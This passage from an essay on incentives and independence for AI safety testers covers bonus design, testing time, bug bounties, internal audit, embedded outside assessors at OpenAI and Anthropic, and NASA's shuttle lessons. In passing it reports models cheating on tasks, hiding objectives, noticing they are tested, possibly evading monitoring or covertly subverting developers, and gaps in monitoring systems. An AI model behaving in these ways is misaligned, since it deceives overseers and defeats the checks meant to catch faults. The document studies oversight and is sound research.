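Suppose, with the same invented values, that staff receive 10% of the value their managers can see. Managers see all the value of a feature but only one in ten of the failures that testing prevents. An hour on features then pays 6, and an hour of testing pays 1 on average, because managers see only 10 of the 100 it is worth. An employee who moves 100 hours from testing to features earns 500 more, and the firm loses 4,000 in value.

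| Policy | Pay for a feature hour | Pay for a testing hour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 1 |
| Raise the testing rate to 60% | 6 | 6 |
| Cut the feature rate to about 1.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Separate the jobs | 6, for developers | Fixed salary, for testers |

**Raising the testing rate** makes the two tasks pay the same on average, but testers' pay then depends heavily on luck. Suppose it takes ten hours to prevent a failure worth 1,000. A tester who works 100 hours prevents ten failures. On average, managers notice one of them and she earns 600, but there is about a 35% chance that they notice none and she earns nothing for the same work. The high rate also encourages her to focus on harms that are easy to demonstrate, since an hour spent on failures that managers always notice would pay 60 rather than an average of 6. She might even let a fault get close to causing harm before reporting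 it.

**Weakening the feature bonus** avoids the gamble but gives everyone less reason to work hard. Some of the best developers may leave for a competitor that pays more for features. The firm also has to tell people how to divide their time, because their pay no longer guides them.

**Separating the jobs** works best in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when the firm can divide tasks freely. One person does the easily measured work for strong bonuses, and another does the rest for steadier pay. But some tasks can't be separated. A developer decides how careful to be with every line she writes, and a bonus for speed still tempts her to be careless. Developers may also stop checking their own work, as some did at Microsoft, and testers on fixed pay will still need the cooperation of colleagues who lose money when a launch is delayed.

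Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss restricting what employees may do instead of paying them to choose well. A firm could reserve one day a week for testing and forbid feature work on that day. With the invented values, those eight hours would gain the firm 320 per employee each week if employees would otherwise have spent them on features. The firm would have to check that employees test on that day, and it might reserve too many hours for a product that is already safe.

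Making prevention easier to see would also help. At the original 10% rate, testing is rewarded as well as building features once managers can see 60% of prevented failures. One method is to plant faults and count how many the testers find. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. A firm can reward such results without waiting for a disaster, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

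All these remedies assume that a testing hour is worth 100 to the firm. If 70 of that is harm prevented to users whom the firm wouldn't have had to compensate, the firm gains only 30. Managers who care only about profit would then prefer features even if they could measure testing perfectly. No bonus scheme would change this, though lawsuits, regulation or managers who care about users could. The example also exaggerates the role of bonuses, since AI firms pay many of their staff in salary and shares. The value of shares depends on the success of the whole company, so a single neglected test makes little difference to it.

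### How long testers get

Time is a reward too, because the time a firm gives testers shows everyone how much it expects from them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had days for a newer model, o3. The Financial Times's sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors.

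A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing, according to Windows Central. Without much better tools, a tester with only a few days would presumably have missed them.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends, rather than the model it released. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. That month it also revised its rules for managing severe risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the new rules called for automated tests that could keep pace with frequent updates, backed up by deeper reviews.

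Software can repeat a thousand old attacks overnight, but it helps less with new kinds of fault or with results that someone has to interpret. METR, for example, estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and METR didn't consider either figure reliable. Running the tasks faster wouldn't have resolved this, because people had to find the cheating and decide how to treat it.

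The Financial Times figures are only a rough measure of the decline, because six months may describe the whole effort on GPT-4, while "days" may describe what particular people had for o3. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR also described its own testing of o3 as done in "a relatively short time" and said that more effort would probably have drawn better performance out of the model. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, which is longer than a few days but still far short of six months.

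Much less is known about 2026. OpenAI says it put the GPT-5.6 models and their safeguards through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general release, using human red-teamers and automated tests. *GPT-5.6*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a similar claim that OpenAI had tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release and was still testing them during a limited preview. Neither statement gives a number of days. "Extensive" could mean more weeks, more people or more computing power, and the company is describing its own work. METR lists the model versions and information it received, but not how long it had them.

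It therefore isn't clear whether testers had more time in 2026 than in 2025. OpenAI's statements suggest that it put more effort into testing, while complaints from staff at the UK's AI Security Institute about an intense schedule suggest that at least some outside testers were still rushed. Companies could settle much of this without revealing trade secrets by publishing the date each group of testers received a near-final version and the date its findings were due.

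More testing time wouldn't solve every problem. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A short test with good access may find more than a long one with poor access. Longer testing can also delay a new model's safety improvements, which matters if the version already in use is worse.

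Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to allocating "appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A firm and its testers may disagree about what is appropriate, but testers can cite the commitment when they ask for more time.

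### A promise of computing power

Testers need computing power as well as time. Running ten thousand varied conversations with a chatbot uses machines that could serve customers or train the next model, so testing competes with the work that brings in money.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then OpenAI had broken up the team and moved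 its remaining members elsewhere.

Superalignment did research, not routine testing, and the account of refused requests relies on unnamed sources. Still, the episode shows how a promised percentage can amount to a small share of a firm's computing power. Suppose a firm has 100 units of computing power a year and promises its safety team 20 units over four years, delivered at five a year. If the firm's capacity doubles annually, the team's share falls from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth, without the firm breaking its promise. Many readers of the announcement probably expected the team to get one-fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

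A budget would be more reliable if the firm stated the amount for each quarter and who could take it away, and published what the team had used. But computing power reserved for a team that isn't ready to use it sits idle, and a fixed share may be too much for one model and too little for the next. A firm could reduce the waste by letting other teams borrow unused machines, as long as the testers could get them back at short notice.

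### Paying for each finding

Bug bounties avoid some of the difficulty of measuring testers' work because they pay outsiders only for faults they can demonstrate. In 2021 Twitter applied the idea to bias in a competition at DEF CON, with prizes of $500 to $3,500. Entrants examined the software that chose how to crop photos for previews. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces, altered them slightly, and found that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant found that it favoured English text over Arabic.

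The judges considered how serious a harm was and how many people it would affect, so entrants had a reason to look for important problems. But Twitter had already found bias in this software and had largely stopped using it, which made the results easy to accept. The competition doesn't show what a firm would do if an outsider exposed bias in a product it was about to launch. In late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed most of the team that had run the competition.

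AI laboratories have mostly paid for findings that are easier to define. OpenAI's bounty programme, started in April 2023, offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded attacks that only got a model to produce harmful text, which OpenAI argued were not separate bugs it could fix one by one. Later programmes partly filled this gap. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round a model's safeguards on many topics, and in 2025 both companies offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. The contract tester who found the dangerous diet advice would have earned nothing from these offers, because her attack worked on only one topic and concerned a different harm.

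Bounties pay only those who succeed. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of safeguards. It estimated that 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying, and it split $55,000 between four of them. That averages about $15 an hour, but 335 participants received nothing. Their failed attempts were also useful because they showed that the safeguards could withstand many attacks. People who do this for fun or reputation may not mind going unpaid, but a firm can't rely on them for months of tedious checking.

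Paying for each report can also attract trivial ones. Suppose a firm pays $200 for any valid report and $15,000 for a serious fault. A tester who files ten minor reports a day earns $20,000 in ten days, while one who spends those ten days finding a serious fault earns $15,000. The firm also has to read all hundred minor reports. The makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bounty programme in January 2026 after receiving too many poor reports, many of them written with AI. They could confirm fewer than one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025.

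A firm can discourage such reports by paying only for findings above a certain severity and by limiting how many open reports a person may have. A small deposit, returned when a report is made in good faith, would discourage more of them, but it would also deter people with little money. Paying employees for each finding is riskier, because a developer could leave a fault in place for a friend on the red team to discover. It probably makes more sense to pay staff a good salary and judge a year's work as a whole, including careful searches that found nothing. Bounties can bring in outsiders with skills the staff lack.

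### Making product teams pay for late repairs

A firm can also give product teams a reason to ask for testers early by making them do late safety repairs themselves. Suppose an early safety review takes a product team five days, and skipping it means a one-in-five chance of a late repair that takes fifty days. If a central safety group does the repairs, the product team saves five days by skipping the review. If the product team has to do them, skipping the review saves the same five days but adds an average of ten days of repairs.

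Google has used a similar arrangement to keep its online services running. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by its engineers, explains that each service has an error budget, an agreed amount of failure allowed in a given period. A service that must work 99.9% of the time can be down for about two hours in 90 days. If the developers use up the budget, they generally have to hold back new features and work on reliability until the service recovers. Developers who want to launch features therefore have a reason to prevent failures.

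Error budgets suit failures that computers can count, such as website outages, which hardly anyone disputes. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is more a matter of judgment. A product team facing a fifty-day repair has a strong reason to argue that the tester's finding is an unlikely case, or to keep her from looking at all. The team may also have disbanded before the fault appears, so that the charge falls on its successors. Charging teams for late repairs could therefore make testers less welcome, unless someone outside the product team decides what they may examine and how serious a finding is.

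## Independence from the teams being tested

Testers are independent when they are free from control by the people whose work they test. This depends on who sets the scope of a test, who pays for it, whom the testers report to, and who may publish the results. A person who judges findings from outside the product team can still be under its influence.

In the counselling-chatbot example, the contract tester had very little independence. The product manager helped choose the list of harms she looked for, the company could decline to renew her contract, and a confidentiality agreement kept her report inside the company. The company could change one of these conditions without changing the others. If the head of the red team reported to the board of directors, for instance, the product manager would find it harder to suppress a finding, but the tester still couldn't look for harms that weren't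 on the list.

Independent testers take no orders from the developers, but they can read the developers' design documents and ask them informally why they chose a particular filter. A firm can isolate its testers from this contact without making them independent, for example by moving them to another building but letting the product manager write their assignments.

### What insiders and outsiders miss

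The people who build a system know where its training data was thin and which filters they wrote in a hurry. They also tend to share the beliefs that led to its faults, which is part of what Ren and colleagues meant by inertia. An outsider is more likely to question those beliefs, but she may not see enough of the system to know which ones matter. With only a chat window, she can show that the chatbot gave dangerous diet advice in four conversations out of ten, but not whether the advice came from dieting forums in the training data or whether an engineer noticed the problem months ago and left it alone.

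In black-box testing, evaluators see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) treats such tests as a useful preliminary check, but argues that evaluators looking for deception need white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings. Apollo evaluates AI models for signs of scheming, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its argument is still strong for deception, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safe in black-box testing.

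Outsiders can more easily refuse to give a verdict, an advantage that access can't provide. According to its list of *Scheming research*, Apollo declined in February 2026 to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained that the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. An employee who had to complete the release paperwork would probably find it harder to leave the assessment section blank.

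### Why red teams fail

The US military faced this trade-off long before AI firms did. In 2003 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Defense Department, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. Its task force used "red team" broadly, to include people who play the enemy, argue against a plan, or offer a second opinion as experienced outsiders. The task force wanted the department to use red teams more, partly because recent military successes might have made the department complacent.

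The task force gave five reasons why red teams fail:

- The team doesn't take its assignment seriously.
- It loses its independence and the bureaucracy captures it.
- It is so far from the people making decisions that it has no influence.
- It has too little contact with the blue team, whose members dismiss it as another critic on the sidelines.
- It leaks its findings, and the people in charge stop trusting it.

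If a commander responds to capture by moving the red team further away, everyone is more likely to ignore it. The task force recommended keeping the team in close contact with the blue team while giving it "top cover", meaning a senior leader who wants its criticism and protects it from the people it annoys. One of its examples was a Navy programme, dating from the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might detect American missile submarines. The programme had a clear enemy to imitate, and the Navy badly wanted its findings.

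The warning about leaks is harder to apply to AI. The task force was advising a department on protecting its own secrets, and publishing a submarine's weakness would help only the enemy. Chatbot users have a legitimate interest in knowing what testers found, and if only the company sees the findings, users have to trust it to act on them. But the warning still partly applies, because executives who expect every finding to reach the press may show testers less.

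The list is based on the experience of the task force's members and the programmes they reviewed, not on a count of failures. Micah Zenko, then a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, reached similar conclusions in *Red Team* (2015), after interviewing more than 200 people who did or used red teaming in the armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies. He advised that a red team should be independent enough to be objective but close enough to the organisation to understand it. He also wanted testers to be sceptical but tactful, and to vary their methods so that nobody can predict them. He warned against testing too often, since constant criticism can exhaust staff and disrupt their work.

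Above all, Zenko thought the boss had to want the red team and be willing to act on bad news. His cases include a small team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that tried to get weapons and fake bombs past airport security in the years before the September 2001 attacks. Its former leader told the commission investigating the attacks that the team had succeeded up to 90% of the time and that the agency did little about it. The team was independent of the airlines and airports it tested, but it reported to officials who were reluctant to confront the airlines, and its independence achieved very little.

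### What NASA learned from Columbia

Money and reporting lines were central to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia that same year. On 16 January 2003, foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but none succeeded. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

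The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. Managers had seen foam strike earlier shuttles without disaster and had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The engineers who studied the strike therefore had to prove that Columbia was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Safety staff attended the meetings but didn't challenge the conclusions.

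The board traced much of this silence to the safety staff's dependence on the shuttle programme. The programme funded them, and they couldn't carry out their own detailed analyses. They could approve the programme's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the programme's managers had nearly all the data. The programme could also grant waivers from its own technical requirements. It had more than 3,000 waivers for its most critical parts, and more than a third of them had gone unreviewed for the past ten years.

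After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office, and NASA created one at its headquarters. But the head of that office had no direct authority over the safety staff in the programmes, whose funding still came from the programmes and field centres. The Columbia board concluded that NASA hadn't done what the commission intended.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would set the technical standards, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. These powers go well beyond letting safety staff attend meetings. If the authority had existed in January 2003, someone outside the programme would have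 decided whether a foam strike was routine.

NASA set up a separate engineering and safety centre in 2003 to run its own tests and analyses. It then gave its chief engineer the technical authority, which he exercised through specialists who each had the final say on one subject. In 2006 it moved much of this authority to engineers at its field centres, who still didn't depend on a programme for their funding. The move brought the authority closer to the people who worked with the hardware every day, but also closer to colleagues with launch deadlines to meet.

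The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. That is weak evidence that the new authority worked, because NASA also redesigned the tank, inspected shuttles in orbit and prepared rescue missions. On the first of these flights, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off again and happened to miss the orbiter. Before the second, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that they opposed a launch. Their independence allowed them to disagree openly, but the decision still belonged to the administrator, Michael Griffin. He listened to them and launched anyway, and the flight went well.

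### Internal audit in an AI firm

In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests how AI firms could build a similar separation into their structure. He borrows a model common in banking, which divides responsibility for risk between three groups. At the chatbot company, the product team would be responsible for the risks of what it builds. Specialists in risk, safety and law would set rules for the product team and challenge its decisions. Internal auditors would check whether both groups were doing their jobs and report to the board of directors.

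The auditors are more independent than the risk specialists because they answer to the board, while the specialists usually answer to the chief executive. Schuett develops this part of the proposal in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He expects internal audit to find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture than managers would, and offer employees somewhere to take a concern. For this to work, the board has to approve the auditors' budget, and the chief executive must not be able to dismiss the head of audit acting alone.

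An auditor can check how the company handles findings without attacking the chatbot again, so the company would not be paying three groups to do the same work. She could take a random sample of twenty serious findings from the past year and check who read each one, what they decided and whether the repair worked. If the company had ignored one serious finding in ten, her sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of those ignored. A few weeks of her time could expose a problem that another hundred attacks on the chatbot would miss.

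Some duplication would remain. Engineers may have to explain the same model to the red team, the risk staff and the auditors, and each group may assume that another has checked the difficult part. A start-up with thirty employees can't afford all three. It could hire an outside auditor for a few weeks a year, or ask a director with relevant experience to review a sample of findings.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a firm down, that senior managers may capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. This last limitation is serious in AI because few auditors understand how firms train models, and few people with that knowledge want to be auditors.

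In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three-lines system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. It found that the system had blurred responsibilities and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI firm that copied the structure but gave the auditor's job to junior staff would probably get the same result.

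### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Internal auditors still work for the firm, and the public rarely sees their reports. An embedded assessor comes from outside but works inside the firm, so they could have both an insider's knowledge and an outsider's freedom. How much of each they have depends on the terms of the arrangement.

OpenAI has used outside evaluators for years, but on terms that gave it considerable control. According to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), confidentiality agreements covered evaluators' pre-release results, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into the safety reports it published with its models. OpenAI has also said that it offers to pay outside evaluators, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

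In July and August 2026, OpenAI tried giving outside evaluators deeper access. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher for three weeks to examine its monitoring system, and the researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. They used OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, and the two groups weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

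On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, in a post that Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. The assessors were Apollo, METR, Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six |
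| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None given |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | None given |

Apollo's team has the clearest assignment, which is to assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that models don't attempt it under strong tests, that they haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI will provide selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. The team's six people will work for four months, or about two person-years, compared with 18 person-days on site for the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident.

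METR will study a single training run, in which OpenAI rewarded a model for doing tasks well. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The two also have a preliminary agreement for another review of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

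Goodfire's role is the least independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Thezvi compares this to contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but it isn't a check on the company.

#### What the assessors may publish

The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication while it deals with a risk. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can remove some of the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the gaps affect its findings. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot. According to thezvi, Transluce can't tell the public what it finds in models that OpenAI uses only internally.

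UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. These are reasonable grounds, but an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't easily judge whether they apply to it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company, will receive unredacted reports and can speak privately with assessors. Disputes go first to an internal safety group and executives, who have a fixed period to resolve them, and then to the committee. Assessors can therefore reach someone above the managers they are criticising, which is probably the strongest part of the arrangement. NASA's safety staff had no comparable route. The FAA case shows why this may not be enough, since the committee must also want to hear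 bad news.

#### What staff may tell them

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher off the record that her team switched off a monitoring tool for a week. Apollo can use the statement to guide its work but can't publish it. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish if it finds independent proof. Otherwise, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the statement officially. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

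These rules protect the engineer, whose name never appears, but OpenAI decides who may talk to the assessors. The assessors can ask to speak to more people, yet if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with an embarrassing story would have good reason to stay quiet, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn over their contact with outside evaluators.

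Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Staff messages there would show what people knew and when, which is often the central question after an incident. They would also contain personal matters and trade secrets, so some limits would be sensible. OpenAI could let assessors search only certain channels over certain dates.

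### Altman's pledge and Anthropic's progress

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November agreements fall short of any ordinary meaning of those words. Employees don't usually need permission to talk to most of their colleagues, and their access isn't limited to four claims or one training run. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

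OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. It called the programme a first phase and linked it to a voluntary White House accord it signed in September with five other technology companies. It is also exploring assessments of its culture and of whether it follows its own safety rules. None of the four current projects checks whether it follows those rules, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

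Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and sets different terms for each group. Varying the terms makes some sense when the tasks differ, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the assessor or the company chose a narrow scope.

Anthropic has gone further with METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders published. A source cited in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

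| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four agreed claims about subversion | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Access | Material relevant to those claims | Similar to internal risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Staff | People OpenAI authorises | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with the same exceptions |
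| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Comment on redactions | May explain how they affect the findings | May say publicly whether they were justified |

The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because METR is its only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. In the lowest, the biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.

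METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Refusing money removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs companies' permission to evaluate unreleased models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was unusually frank about how it had accommodated the several companies it assessed. It gave them the option of withdrawing without public notice, challenged relatively few redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Some of these choices are ordinary good judgment, but an evaluator that companies couldn't turn away would have had less reason to let them withdraw without public notice.

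Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Many bank examiners depend on fees from the banks they supervise, but the fees are compulsory, and a bank can't remove an examiner because it dislikes her report. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their evaluators and could end the arrangements.

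The small number of researchers is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a leading AI lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. AI can help them read, but not yet reliably. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, said the AI agents they relied on heavily for analysis often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Six people can still do useful work if they choose a few questions carefully, but readers shouldn't assume the team cleared a topic it didn't examine.

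### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Most outside researchers test AI companies' public products without pay or inside access. This leaves them free to choose their subjects and publish their findings, but gives them no protection if the company objects. In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce scenes from well-known films, and the company suspended his account.

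Companies' terms of service often forbid the behaviour that testing requires, such as trying to get harmful answers from a chatbot. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues therefore asked AI developers to promise not to sue testers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one). The legal safe harbour would cover people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting faults. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

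The technical version is difficult because someone who wants bomb-making instructions can also claim to be a researcher. The company can't tell the two apart from one conversation, and it has a legitimate reason to block both. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. Outside vetting would also stop a company from approving only friendly researchers. But it would favour people with university posts over someone like Southen, so an appeals process would still be necessary.

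Some companies had promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but those promises often didn't cover reports of biased or dangerous AI answers. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard terms that extend this protection to good-faith AI research. The terms bind only the companies that adopt them.

In 2024 the Library of Congress refused to exempt research into harmful AI output from the US copyright law that restricts getting around digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts rather than the ban on breaking locks. If that is right, a promise not to sue would do little for researchers who can no longer log in.

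## The power to delay or stop a release

An outside researcher with a user account can show that a model is dangerous but cannot decide whether the company keeps selling it. Most testers inside the firm also lack stopping power, which is the formal power to delay or halt training or a release rather than just advise on it.

### Four degrees of power

The contract tester who found the counselling chatbot's dangerous diet advice nine days before launch could have any of four rights. If she has only the right to be informed, the product manager tells her the launch decision once it is final. If she has the right to advise, she can argue for a delay beforehand, but the manager can ignore her. If she can require a written answer, the manager may still launch but must first sign a note explaining why the risk is acceptable. If she can stop the release, the launch waits until she withdraws her objection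 or someone senior to them both overrules her.

Requiring a written answer is very easy to introduce and probably does more than it seems to. Most managers would hesitate to sign a statement approving the launch of a chatbot that has told a tester how to hide skipped meals from her family. An auditor or a court can also read the answer later. But a manager who launches a product every month may soon reuse the same answer each time.

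One person can have different powers over different decisions. An engineer on call at night may be free to halt a training run but have no say over next month's launch.

### Who holds which power

OpenAI has published the most detail about its chain of decisions, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Staff run automated tests on every new frontier model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and it can ask for deeper tests, including human red teaming. It then reads a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends a release, more evaluation or stronger protections.

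The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Above him, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse his decision. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general recorded that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

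*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, includes two other developers. Their entries in the table may be out of date, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Who | Power over a release, on paper |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's employees in general | To be informed: they may request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation |
| OpenAI's testers | To advise, through their reports |
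| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | To advise |
| OpenAI's chief executive | To stop, unless the board reverses him |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | To require an answer, and to stop |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | To review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board | To consider high-risk cases that managers escalate |

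OpenAI's testers advise a group that also has only an advisory role. However, that group makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, and a model outside the framework doesn't go through any of the process.

Staff lower down have more power over training than over releases. Since August 2026, OpenAI has sent alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries to its safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, on-call staff looked at a puzzling alert and advised that the run could continue. The new rule makes pausing the default, which it does not seem to have been before.

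### The night before Challenger

The best-known case of a reversed burden of proof is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings between the booster segments too stiff to seal the joints. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers wanted to wait until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest at any previous launch.

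NASA's managers criticized the evidence, which had a weakness. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on the coldest earlier flight, but also on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its advice against launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

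Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that contractors normally had to prove a shuttle was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues had to prove it wasn't. Their evidence was too thin to settle the question either way, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

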